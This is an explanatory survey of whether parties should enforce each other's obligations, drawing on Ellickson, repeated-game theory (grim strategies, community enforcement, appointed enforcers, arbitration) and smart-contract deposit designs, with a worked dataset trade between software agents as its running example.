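# Should each party enforce the other's obligations? Precedents from mechanism design, social choice and decentralised norm enforcement

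## What it means for one party to enforce another's obligation

An obligation is something one party owes another, either because they agreed on it or because a norm binds them both. Enforcing it means checking whether the party that owes it has performed, deciding whether any failure is a breach, and imposing a consequence if it is. States enforce many obligations between people through police and courts, but much enforcement falls to the people directly involved, their neighbours and business partners, or private bodies such as trade associations and sports federations. Designers of systems in which software agents make agreements with each other have to choose among similar enforcers.

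Suppose that one software agent agrees to deliver a dataset to another in return for computing credits. The buyer transfers the credits and receives an empty archive. Monitoring, the task of noticing the failure, will probably fall to the buyer because it opens the file. Judging whether the seller is at fault is harder than it looks, because the seller may reply that it sent a complete file which the buyer's storage then corrupted, or that an outage excuses the failure. Even if both agents know what happened, neither may be able to prove it to an outsider. Economists call such a fact observable to the parties but not verifiable. The remaining task is sanctioning, in which the buyer or other agents stop trading with the seller, or the marketplace where the two met suspends the seller's account.

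One party can monitor, judge and sanction, but it doesn't have to do all three. The buyer might monitor, an arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance might judge, and the marketplace might sanction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same division in software. A Detector identifies actions that a norm regulates, an Evaluator decides whether an action violates the norm and which sanction fits, and an Executor applies the sanction. Two further components check whether past sanctions had any effect and revise the norms accordingly.

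Human institutions split the tasks too. In *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes the response to the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez biting the Italian defender Giorgio Chiellini at the 2014 World Cup. None of the four match officials saw the bite. Chiellini bared his shoulder to persuade them to send Suárez off, so the victim reported the breach but had no power to rule on it. Two days later the Disciplinary Committee of FIFA, the world football federation, banned Suárez from football for four months and from nine national-team matches, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. FIFA's appeal committee and the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a non-state arbitral body, upheld the penalties. Brazilian prosecutors brought no case, and Ellickson found no sign that opponents took revenge on the pitch.

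### Permission, duty and the form of the sanction

"The buyer enforces the seller's obligation" can mean that the buyer may do so or that it must. If it may, it can cut the seller off or let the matter drop, and nobody has grounds for complaint either way. This permission matters because many sanctions would otherwise be breaches themselves. A buyer that has promised monthly payments and stops paying after one empty archive has broken its own promise, unless the contract lets it suspend payment. Panther (1998), in the encyclopedia survey *Non-Legal Sanctions*, uses the term "extra-legal" for sanctions that infringe the legal rights of the person sanctioned, such as those of organised crime.

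When a party has a duty to enforce another's obligation, failing to enforce it is itself a breach. Yan and colleagues give an example. A norm obliges an agent called alice to bring about a certain state within three seconds. If alice fails and no emergency excuses the failure, the program creates a fine, and a second norm obliges another agent, bob, to apply it within two seconds. If bob does not, the program creates a sanction against bob, which is removal from the system. Neither norm obliges anyone to carry out that removal.

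The gap at the end of the alice-and-bob program is an old problem. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took it from the Roman poet Juvenal. If guardians need guarding, so do the guardians of the guardians, and the supply of guardians is finite. Hurwicz thought the problem was less serious in practice than this regress suggests. Some rules need no human guardian, such as when a device slashes the tyres of any car leaving a car park by an unauthorised exit. In other cases, people he called intervenors have the standing and the inclination to discipline corrupt enforcers below them, though he allowed that such people may be rare. A duty to enforce therefore requires more of a system than a permission does, since somebody has to watch the enforcer as well as the original debtor. A permission avoids that burden, but some breaches then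 go unanswered because the victim is weak, busy or forgiving.

Sanctions also differ in what they require of the party that imposes them. Withholding means ending or suspending one's own cooperation. Costly punishment means using one's own resources to make the violator worse off, for instance by spending computing time to flood the seller with junk requests. According to Panther, the two parties to an exchange usually sanction each other by ending it. That works only if the violator has something to lose, which Panther, following the lawyer David Charny, describes as a bond that the other side can confiscate. The bond may be no more than the expected value of future trade, in which case a seller that never expects to meet the buyer again has nothing to lose.

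### Five controllers of behaviour

Ellickson first sorted the possible enforcers into five "controllers" in his 1991 book *Order Without Law*. The table lists his categories, the rules and sanctions he attaches to each, and their counterparts in the dataset trade.

| Controller | Rules | Sanction | Kind of enforcement | In the dataset trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor | Internalised norms, personal ethics | Self-sanction | Self-enforcement | The seller counts default as a cost in its own planning |
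| The person acted upon | Norms, contracts | Personal self-help | Counterparty | The buyer stops trading with the seller |
| Diffuse social forces | Norms | Vicarious self-help | Community | Other agents refuse the seller's offers |
| Organisations | Organisation rules | Organisation enforcement | Specialised | The marketplace suspends the seller |
| Governments | Law | State enforcement | Specialised | A court orders the seller's owner to pay |

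In counterparty enforcement, the party that was owed the performance enforces the obligation. In community enforcement, peers who had no part in the dealing enforce it, usually by refusing to cooperate with the violator. In specialised enforcement, an agent or body appointed for the task does so. Whether enforcement is counterparty or community depends on whom the breach hurts. When a member of a group overuses a shared resource, everyone else in the group is a victim, so Panther treats punishment by all of them as second-party control.

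Groups often have rules about who may enforce an obligation, which Ellickson calls controller-selecting rules. Roller derby skaters in the United States, who compete under invented names, take disputes with each other over a name to the managers of a private register, but their norms let them use trademark law against an outsider such as a film-maker. The ranchers of Shasta County, California, whose norms kept disputes over straying cattle out of court, made a similar distinction between insiders and outsiders. Deciding whether each party should enforce the other's obligations means choosing a controller-selecting rule, and a group can choose different rules for different kinds of breach.

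The controllers also depend on one another. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, a review of Ellickson's book, objected that the book understated the importance of law, because law had already settled who owned the land and what counted as a proper fence before any neighbour took a remedy into his own hands. Ellickson himself writes of feedback between the controllers. Evidence that counterparties enforce well in some setting may therefore be evidence about counterparties backed by a functioning legal system.

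### The trade in numbers

Suppose that performing lowers a party's own payoff by 1 and raises the other party's by 3. The loss is small because the seller already has the data and can easily copy it, and the buyer would otherwise leave its credits idle. If both perform, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If only one performs, it gets −1 and the party that defaults gets 3. If both default, each gets 0. The table lists the seller's payoff first.

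| | Buyer performs | Buyer defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Seller performs | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Seller defaults | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual performance is not an equilibrium, because either party can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defaulting, but mutual default is, because a party that performs alone drops from 0 to −1. This structure is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither party lacks information, so better understanding or communication would not help, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out. A binding commitment by one party to perform if and only if the other does would help.

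Enforcement can take the place of such a commitment. Default saves a party exactly 1 whatever the other side does, so performance is the better choice if every default, and nothing else, brings a sanction worth more than 1. In practice, monitors miss some defaults and judges sanction some parties that performed. If a sanction of size *s* follows a default with probability *p* and a performance with probability *q*, a party that maximises its expected payoff will perform only when (*p* − *q*)*s* is greater than 1. With half of all defaults caught and no false convictions, the sanction has to exceed 2. If a quarter of those who perform are also sanctioned, it has to exceed 4. Worse monitoring or judging therefore requires a harsher sanction, and when *p* equals *q*, no sanction of any size gives a party a reason to perform.

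The same payoffs show the problem with letting the counterparty judge. Suppose the buyer may keep its credits whenever it finds the seller in breach. A buyer that receives a good dataset and declares it defective then gets 3, the same as if it had cheated openly. The buyer can monitor the seller without this problem as long as someone else checks its claims.

If the agents trade every week, future payoffs also matter. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is today's value of a payoff of 1 received one period later. It can reflect impatience or, as Panther notes, the chance that the relationship survives into the next period. With δ at 0.9, next week's 2 is worth 1.8 today, and all future weeks of mutual performance together are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) = 18. A seller that gives them up for a one-time gain of 1 is worse off. With δ at 0.2, they are worth only 0.5, which is less than the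 gain, so the threat of losing them will not restrain the seller.

A threat must also be one that the threatener would carry out. Suppose that after a single trade, either side can give up 1 of its own payoff to cut the other's by 2, and both announce that they will do so if cheated. If each believes the other, default yields 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from performing, and mutual performance becomes a Nash equilibrium. But a cheated buyer has a payoff of −1, and punishing would lower it to −2. A self-interested buyer would not punish, and a seller that foresees this will default. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that arise only after a breach.

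Withholding does better by this standard. If both sides default every week after a breach, neither can gain by performing alone, so the cheated party has no reason to stop withholding. Panther concludes more generally that motivating sanctions is no longer a problem when the sanction is itself an equilibrium of the single trade. Peers outside the original deal are harder to motivate, since they may lose profitable trades by refusing to deal with the cheat. An agent that keeps its own promises but leaves others to bear this loss is a second-order free rider.

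### Why theories of rules tend to assume enforcement

Mechanism design studies whether rules can lead self-interested players to bring about a given social goal. In Eric Maskin's words, the equilibrium outcomes should "coincide with the desirable outcomes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines its field as the study of how procedures such as voting turn individual preferences or judgments into collective decisions. Mechanism design usually describes a rule as a function from strategies to outcomes, and social choice theory as a function from votes to a decision. Neither function represents participants who disregard the result.

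Hurwicz thought economists had paid far more attention to the information a mechanism needs than to how it is carried out. He rejected the common claim that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing, because people who make it compare a player's equilibrium strategy only with other legal strategies and assume that something ensures the promised outcome. In the dataset trade, the legal game might let the agents bargain over price and quality, with delivery and payment following automatically. What Hurwicz called the "true game" also includes the illegal move of taking the credits and sending nothing. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones, and the enforcer must also be a player in the true game, with its own payoffs.

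### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory can establish that an arrangement would be stable among agents with given aims and information, but it is much weaker at predicting what people will do. Repeated games often have infinitely many equilibria, and Panther reports no accepted theory of which one people will reach. Many models of group punishment also assume that everyone sees every breach, so they leave out the task of monitoring.

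In laboratory experiments, researchers can give one group of participants the power to impose fines and deny it to another, so the cause of any difference in behaviour is fairly clear. Experiments also reveal motives, such as anger and guilt, that the simplest models omit. But the participants are mostly strangers who play for small sums over an hour or two, without the reputations that people build over a career.

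Field and historical cases involve real stakes and long relationships, but the same fact often fits rival explanations. Ellickson observes that nineteenth-century whalers never formed an association to govern their disputes. Their informal system may have worked well enough, or free riders may have blocked an association that would have served everybody better. He concedes that the record is consistent with either explanation.

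In simulations and experiments with artificial agents, a researcher can control exactly who monitors, judges and sanctions, and can repeat the run thousands of times. The alice-and-bob program demonstrates that software can represent a duty to enforce and attach a penalty to neglecting it. It does not show whether an agent with goals of its own would find it worthwhile to impose the fine. Experiments with agents that learn or deliberate can test this, though the answer will depend on the agents' training and the experimenter's choice of payoffs.

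## Repeated-game theory: the counterparty, the community or an appointed enforcer

Repeated-game theory studies players who meet repeatedly and can base their current behaviour on what happened before. Its standard models contain no court or police force, so some player must be willing to impose any sanction. To compare enforcers in such a model, a theorist must specify what each one knows and what it would lose by punishing.

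### Two agents that keep trading

When the buyer and seller of the dataset trade meet every week, the threat of losing all future trade deters default at a δ of 0.9 but not at 0.2, and the exact threshold lies in between. Suppose that both perform for as long as neither has defaulted, and that after the first default both withhold for good. A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, calls this the grim strategy. A party that always performs receives 2 a week, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A party that defaults receives 3 now and nothing in any later week. Neither gains by defaulting if

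2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

Nobody outside the trade has to know about the breach or act on it, because the victim saw it and refusing to trade again is enough punishment.

Permanent withholding hurts the victim as much as the cheat. After receiving an empty archive, the buyer might propose to forget the matter and keep trading, and the seller would gladly agree. A seller that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raised this objection to subgame-perfect equilibrium, which allows threats that both players would want to abandon together. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the future it prescribes after one history is never worse for both players than the future it prescribes after another. The grim strategy fails this test because both parties prefer trading forever to withholding forever.

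Farrell and Maskin illustrate the remedy with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has the same payoffs as the dataset trade. The cheat has to perform while the victim defaults, and then both return to performing. In the week after the empty archive, the seller delivers a good dataset and the buyer pays nothing. The buyer gets 3 that week instead of 2, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The seller gained 1 by defaulting and loses 3 a week later, so it does not gain overall if 3δ is at least 1. The seller must also be willing to make amends. If it refuses, it gets nothing that week and faces the same demand the next, so it will agree only if the discounted value of −1 now and 2 in every later week is at least zero. Both conditions require δ ≥ 1/3. In this trade, the possibility of renegotiation changes the form of the sanction without requiring more patience.

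That result does not carry over to every relationship. Farrell and Maskin show that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit in a renegotiation-proof way only if each receives almost a third of it or more. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, they find no renegotiation-proof outcome better than that of a single play. The remedy requires an action that hurts the cheat without hurting the victim, and some games have none. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an incorrect step in the proof of the general result and repaired the proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The dataset trade does not depend on that proof, because anyone can check the trade's conditions by hand.

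Compensation again gives a buyer that judges its own case a reason to make false claims, because its payoff is 1 higher in a week of amends than in a week of ordinary trade. False claims cannot succeed in Farrell and Maskin's model, where each player sees exactly what the other did, but they might succeed between agents that can disagree about the facts.

### Twenty agents that seldom meet the same partner

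Now a random draw pairs 20 agents each week, with δ still at 0.9. A seller gains 1 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer withholds afterwards, the seller loses 2 in each week the draw would have paired them again, which has probability 1/19. The discounted weights of all future weeks sum to δ/(1 − δ) = 9, so the expected loss is 2 × (1/19) × 9 = 0.95, and counterparty enforcement narrowly fails. In a group of 18 it would narrowly succeed, with a loss of 1.06. If all 19 others in the group of 20 withhold, the seller loses 18.

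The victim's own threat therefore weakens as the group grows, while the threat of general exclusion does not. But the other 18 agents did not see the breach, so they can act against the seller only if something prompts them to.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, developed the idea for players who cannot tell whom they are facing. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the strategy in both papers, a player who meets a defection defects on all future partners, who then do the same. Players learn that someone has defected when a partner defects on them, so the group does not need to identify defectors or keep records.

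In the group of 20, a single breach leaves two agents defaulting, the cheat and its victim. A week later there are usually four, and after five weeks more than 19 on average. If the cheat keeps defaulting, it collects about 10 in present value before trade dies out. Performing would have earned it 2/(1 − δ) = 20, so the prospect of contagion deters it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) points out, however, that a cheated player may be tempted to keep cooperating, because each default of its own hastens the collapse that will hurt it too. Ellison made the punishments temporary to restore the incentive to pass them on.

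Contagion punishes the innocent along with the guilty, and an accident can start it as easily as fraud. If each of 20 agents trades once a week and defaults by mistake in 1 per cent of its trades, the chance of at least one default in a given week is 18 per cent. Under permanent contagion, the first default ends trade for everyone. Ellison constructed a contagious equilibrium that survives small amounts of noise and stays nearly efficient, disputing the view that such equilibria must be extraordinarily fragile. But according to *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, Kandori's model excludes noise altogether, and Ellison's result holds in the limit as the noise vanishes. A marketplace of software agents with ordinary rates of network failure may be far from that limit.

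Kandori's other result uses more information. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically, the community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. An agent can then refuse to deal with the one seller who has a bad label and trade with the rest. But somebody has to keep the labels accurate, and the obvious source of information about a breach is the victim.

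### Why a victim may keep quiet

Ali and Miller asked whether the victim would report. In their main example, Ann, Bob and Carol each have a separate partnership with each of the others. Each pair meets at random times at an average rate λ, and outsiders see neither the meetings nor what happens in them. When two partners meet, they first tell each other about past dealings, and they can leave things out but cannot invent anything. Each then chooses a level of effort *a*, which costs *a*² and gives the partner *a* + *a*². Greater effort benefits both partners but makes cheating more tempting, so the highest effort they can sustain measures how strong their enforcement is.

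If only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, she will work if what she could save by not working, *a*², is no more than the value of her future with Bob, λ*a*/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. The highest sustainable effort is therefore λ/*r*. Setting λ equal to *r* makes this limit 1. If a device revealed every dealing to everyone, Ann would lose both partners by cheating one, and the limit would rise to 2. Without the device, Ann might meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her as well. That possibility lowers the limit to 1.25, which is still higher than when only Bob punishes her, provided that Bob tells Carol the truth when he meets her.

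Bob has a reason not to tell Carol. Suppose that the rule is permanent exclusion and that Ann has just cheated him. If he tells Carol, they both drop Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other, so they can sustain an effort of only 1, and Bob's payoff from that meeting and all later ones is 2. If he says nothing, Carol, unaware of the cheating, makes an effort of 1.25, while Bob makes none and gets 1.25 + 1.25² = 2.81. His future with Ann was part of what kept him honest towards Carol, and permanent exclusion ends that future. He neither fears revenge from Ann nor objects to her being punished.

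Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion never gives a player more than enforcement by counterparties alone would, whatever the size of the group. Forgiveness can improve on this because, if Ann will eventually return, Bob still has a future with her to protect, and cheating Carol would put it at risk. In a group of *n* players, temporary exclusion does strictly better than permanent exclusion if *r* is less than 2λ(*n* − 3). With λ equal to *r*, any group of four or more meets this condition. In their construction, each excluded player returns at an independent random time. If all of them returned at once, the gain would disappear, since an innocent player would no longer risk being shut out after the others had returned.

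The proof relies on a rather extreme history, in which every other player has recently cheated the one who must now decide whether to report. In a group of 20 with one known cheat, a victim that expects the remaining 18 agents to go on trading would risk about 17 to gain 1 by cheating one of them. Agents that reason through to the remote cases might still behave as Ali and Miller predict, but those that look only at the present situation would probably report.

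Records can also solve the problem. If outsiders know when each pair met, they can tell that a partner who produces no account of a meeting is hiding something, and permanent exclusion works again. Ali and Miller mention a scheme in which partners sign and time-stamp a statement that they intend to deal, and send it to a public repository before they begin. The scheme fails if outsiders can verify only the time of the meeting, because the cheat and the victim would both rather say that all went well. So a marketplace that wants its members to exclude cheats should record deliveries as well as transactions.

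### An appointed enforcer

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, add a player whose only task is costly punishment, and they look for the arrangement that supports the most cooperation at a given discount factor. Their basic group consists of *k* producers and one enforcer. Each period has two stages:

- **Cooperation.** Every producer chooses a level of effort *x*. It costs the producer *x* and gives each other member of the group, including the enforcer, a benefit *f*(*x*). The benefit grows with effort, but at a falling rate.
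- **Punishment.** The enforcer observes these choices and decides how severely to punish each producer. A punishment of *y* costs the enforcer *y* and reduces the producer's payoff by *g*(*y*).

The function *g* stands for the enforcement technology. Acemoglu and Wolitzky intend it to cover the cost and risk of investigating, pursuing and punishing offenders, so a steep *g* means that a little work by the enforcer hurts the offender a lot. If the game lasted only one period, producers would make no effort and the enforcer would punish no one, so both must be motivated by what they expect to happen in later periods.

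Under the strategy that Acemoglu and Wolitzky call one-time enforcer punishment, all producers choose the same *x*. If one of them chooses anything else, the enforcer punishes that producer once, at level *y*, and in the next period everyone behaves as if nothing had happened. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop cooperating permanently. The strategy is an equilibrium when two conditions hold:

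*x* ≤ *g*(*y*)

*y* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] *k f*(*x*)

The condition on *x* deters producers from shirking, because a producer that shirks saves at most *x* but loses *g*(*y*). The condition on *y* ensures that the enforcer punishes shirking, because failing to do so saves it *y* but forfeits the benefit of *k* producers' effort in every later period. More cooperation makes the enforcer's future more valuable, so it is willing to punish more harshly, which in turn supports more cooperation. Cooperation is greatest when both conditions hold with equality.

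If the group has no enforcer and all *k* + 1 members produce, the best they can do is the grim strategy, which supports any effort up to *x* = δ*k f*(*x*). This expression lacks the factor 1/(1 − δ) because a producer under the grim strategy must exert effort in every period to keep the others cooperating, while an enforcer incurs a loss only once to preserve all future cooperation. Patience therefore favours the appointed enforcer, and a larger group does too.

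A group can also combine the two sanctions. In the combination that Acemoglu and Wolitzky study, the enforcer punishes the offender, the other producers make no effort for one period, and the offender "repents" by working alone in that period. The table applies their formulas to a group of four with δ = 0.2 and *f*(*x*) = √*x*. It gives the highest effort that each arrangement can sustain when one unit of the enforcer's work lowers the offender's payoff by 2, and when it lowers it by 0.5.

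| Arrangement | Effective enforcement (2 per unit) | Ineffective enforcement (0.5 per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Four producers, grim strategy | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Three producers, enforcer alone | 2.25 | 0.14 |
| Three producers, enforcer plus one period of withholding | 1.21 | 0.33 |

When enforcement is effective, withholding by the other producers cuts the sustainable effort almost in half. The offender loses 0.4*f*(*x*) in present value, but so does the enforcer, who also depends on the producers' cooperation and will therefore put 0.4*f*(*x*) less into punishing. If each additional unit of the enforcer's work reduces the offender's payoff by 2 units, the offender avoids 0.8*f*(*x*) of punishment in return for losing 0.4*f*(*x*) of cooperation. If it reduces the payoff by only 0.5, the offender avoids 0.2*f*(*x*), and the withholding is worthwhile. The break-even point is a reduction of exactly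 one unit, above which the optimal arrangement leaves all punishment of producers to the enforcer. The right-hand column also shows that a group with a weak enforcer can do worse than a group with none, because it has given up a producer and gained little deterrence.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that a single punishment, as severe as the enforcer is willing to make it, works better than punishing the same offence repeatedly. An offender that expects further punishment whatever it does has little reason to resume work in the meantime, and its work is part of the enforcer's reward. Spreading the punishment for each offence over several periods also helps a producer that plans never to work, because it delays some of that producer's punishment.

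Hurwicz asked who guards the guardians, and in this model the producers do. They never withhold cooperation from one another over an ordinary offence, but they all withhold it if the enforcer neglects its duty. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider enforcers who can punish each other, and a hierarchy in which each level punishes the one below and the producers' threat applies to the top level. They argue that the same threat would stop an enforcer from robbing producers, as long as robbery is as easy to observe as neglect.

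An arrangement of this kind copes with accidents better than contagion does. A producer's slip leads to one punishment and a return to normal, and cooperation collapses only if the enforcer slips too. If each kind of slip has a probability of 1 per cent, the probability that a given producer slips and the enforcer then fails to punish it is 0.01 per cent. But the collapse that threatens a negligent enforcer would also hurt every producer, so Farrell and Maskin's objection to the grim strategy seems to apply here too. After one lapse, the producers and the enforcer would all prefer to carry on as before. If the enforcer expects them to, it has less reason to do its job. A group could avoid this if it could replace the enforcer without stopping work, but the basic model does not include that option.

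Acemoglu and Wolitzky's cleanest results assume that everyone observes everything. They extend these results to settings where enforcers are fully informed but producers observe only their own dealings and their current partners' most recent ones. When enforcers know less than producers, the optimum can change. In one example, a three-strikes rule raises the sustainable effort from 493.827 to 493.830 because the enforcer doesn't realise when an offender is on its last chance. This shows that the result doesn't hold in general, but the difference is too small to matter in practice. A more serious limitation here is that nobody in the model disputes whether a producer shirked. The theory supports having an appointed enforcer impose sanctions, but it doesn't address who should judge whether an obligation was broken.

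### When a conviction is news

Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, people exchange some tasks informally within a community and others on a wider market, where trade is more productive. The community enforces its own exchanges by ostracism. The government enforces market contracts, and its probability of catching cheats depends on how much it spends. It publishes the names of people it convicts, and their communities then ostracise them too.

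In the dataset trade, suppose a court catches a quarter of all defaults and convicts no innocent party. A fine then has to exceed 4 to outweigh a gain of 1 from defaulting. If a conviction also loses the offender community trade worth 3, a fine of just over 1 is enough. The government can therefore spend less on detection or impose milder penalties and still deter defaults equally well.

Three differences in the assumptions account for most of the disagreement. First, everyone in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main model already knows who shirked, so the community learns nothing from the enforcer's punishment, whereas in Jackson and Xing's model it learns of the breach from the conviction. Second, Jackson and Xing's communities exclude only the offender, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky's producers can withhold cooperation only by reducing effort that benefits the whole group. Third, Jackson and Xing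 treat enforcement as a service that a society buys. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer decides for itself whether to punish, and its own reward falls when producers withhold cooperation.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a version in which producers can ostracise individuals. An enforcer with good enough technology still works alone there, so targeting by itself does not settle who should enforce. When the enforcer is weak, ostracism replaces repentance as the supplement. Jackson and Xing find a similar pattern. When government enforcement is very cheap, people should make all their exchanges on the market. A mixture of market and community exchange is best when enforcement is moderately expensive, and beyond some higher cost people should exchange only within their communities. The transitions are abrupt because a community with too few exchanges has too little to withhold and cannot enforce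 even those. In both models, a combination of enforcers is therefore best when official enforcement is mediocre.

Jackson and Xing report that national income correlates positively with the product of community strength and the rule of law, which fits their theory, but they warn against reading it as causal. They also find that corruption can undermine the combination of community and government enforcement. If corrupt officials convict innocent people, a conviction becomes weaker evidence of cheating, and people value their reputations less because they may lose them through no fault of their own. Past a certain level of corruption, communities stop ostracising people the government convicts, and the deterrent effect of enforcement drops suddenly. An agent marketplace that published unreliable findings of breach would face the same danger.

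### When the parties disagree about what happened

All the arrangements so far require the parties, or at least the enforcer, to know whether a breach occurred. Suppose instead that the seller sends what it believes is a complete file and the buyer receives an empty one. Under the grim strategy, trade ends. Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy in which each party does whatever the other did the week before, avoids that outcome but starts a cycle of retaliation. The buyer withholds payment in the second week because of the empty file. The seller believes it has always performed, so it takes this for an unprovoked default and withholds the file in the third week. The buyer, which pays that week because the seller delivered in the second, also sees an unprovoked default and withholds payment in the fourth.

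The two agents now take turns cheating each other, and each averages 1 a week instead of 2. With δ at 0.9, the relationship from the second week onward is worth about 11 to the buyer and 9 to the seller, compared with 20 to each without the error. Greater patience doesn't help. The quarrel would end if the seller accepted one week's retaliation as deserved, but the seller doesn't know it made a mistake, and the buyer has an interest in claiming that it did.

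Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, model errors of this kind. A player can give its partner a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, and the interaction continues with a fixed probability *w*. The dataset trade has the same form, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. With probability *e*, a player who means to cooperate fails to do so but believes it has cooperated, while the partner sees what happened. Boyd and Mathew propose arbitration tit-for-tat, in which players who disagree about the past ask a third party and both act on its account. The arbitrator imposes no penalty, so any sanction still comes from the counterparty.

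Whichever way the arbitrator rules, and even if the ruling is wrong, both parties do better than they would in the cycle of retaliation. If the arbitrator finds against the seller, the seller performs for a week without payment and trade then returns to normal. The relationship is then worth 21 to the buyer and 17 to the seller. If the arbitrator wrongly clears the seller, the buyer bears its loss from the first week, normal trade resumes at once, and the relationship is worth 20 to each party.

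The arbitrator must still be somewhat accurate to deter deliberate cheating. A seller that defaults on purpose gains 1 and, if the arbitrator finds against it, loses 3 a week later, which is worth 2.7 today. The arbitrator must therefore uphold at least 37 per cent of justified complaints. Unfounded complaints are a smaller problem. If the arbitrator wrongly upholds 30 per cent of them, a dishonest buyer can expect to gain 0.27 from a false claim, so a fee of 0.3 per hearing would deter such claims. Boyd and Mathew reach a similar conclusion by a more general method. With a moderately accurate arbitrator, their strategy is stable against players who always defect, ignore the arbitrator or call on it unnecessarily, and it can survive frequent errors, costly hearings and some bias.

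In *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common*, Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with people playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which errors occurred. Players who both used the arbitrator and forgave had the highest average payoffs.

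## Mechanism design: deposits, challenges and paid monitors

An arbitrator helps two agents that expect to keep trading. In a one-off sale, a cheated buyer has no future trade to withhold, so the rules of the sale have to include a penalty for cheating. Mechanism designers have tried holding the parties' money as a deposit, letting one party challenge the other's statements at a price, and paying other agents to look for breaches.

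### Deposits that the buyer releases

A blockchain is a ledger maintained jointly by many computers so that no single party controls it. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021), a paper on generating programs with computer-checked proofs of correctness, includes a smart contract for selling goods delivered outside the blockchain. For an item priced at *x*, the buyer and seller each lock up 2*x*, and the buyer's 2*x* includes the price. When the buyer confirms that the item has arrived, the buyer can withdraw *x* and the seller 3*x*.

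Suppose a dataset costs the seller 2 to supply, is worth 14 to the buyer and has a price of 10. Each party locks up 20. If the buyer never confirms, all 40 stay locked permanently. The table lists the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer confirms | Buyer does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers | 8, 4 | −22, −6 |
| Seller sends nothing | 10, −10 | −20, −20 |

The buyer does better in both rows by confirming. After receiving an empty archive, it is down 20 credits and can recover 10 by declaring the sale a success. A seller that works this out sends nothing and makes 10 instead of 8. If the seller believed that the buyer would refuse to confirm an empty archive, it would deliver, and mutual performance would be a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because the buyer would have to give up 10 credits to carry out the threat.

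A larger deposit makes the threat even less believable. If the buyer's deposit were 100, refusing would cost it 110, while confirming would still cost only 10. The deposit does prevent a different fraud, in which the buyer keeps a good dataset and denies having received it. The buyer is in a stronger position if the seller can still deliver late, because the seller could spend 2 to release the 30 it has locked up. But the seller can also hold out, and the rules do not determine which of them gives in. The paper's proof of correctness does not cover these incentives, because it assumes that both parties follow the protocol to the end.

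Two working systems, BitHalo and BitBay, also return deposits only if both parties confirm the sale. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) reports that neither system offers another way to resolve a dispute, and proposes an alternative for digital goods.

### Letting the contract check delivery

In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's design, the contract can check the delivery for itself. It uses a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file with that hash is practically impossible. The sale has five steps:

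1. The seller publishes a contract that states the price and the hash of the dataset, and pays in a deposit.
2. The buyer pays in the price and a deposit of its own.
3. The seller signs and encrypts the dataset and sends it to the buyer.
4. The buyer decrypts the file, computes its hash, and either accepts or complains. To complain, it forwards the seller's signed message to the contract.
5. If the buyer accepts, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, the contract computes the hash. A wrong hash costs the seller its deposit, and the buyer gets all its money back. A correct hash costs the buyer its deposit, and the seller gets the price.

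Part of a forfeited deposit pays for the computation and the contract destroys the rest, so neither party profits from the other's penalty.

With deposits of 10, a buyer that receives the wrong file breaks even by complaining and loses 10 by accepting. If the file is right, the buyer gains 4 by accepting and loses 6 by complaining. The buyer therefore complains only when the file is wrong, and a seller that sends the wrong file loses 10. The buyer's threat to complain is credible here because complaining recovers its money. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honest trade is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits.

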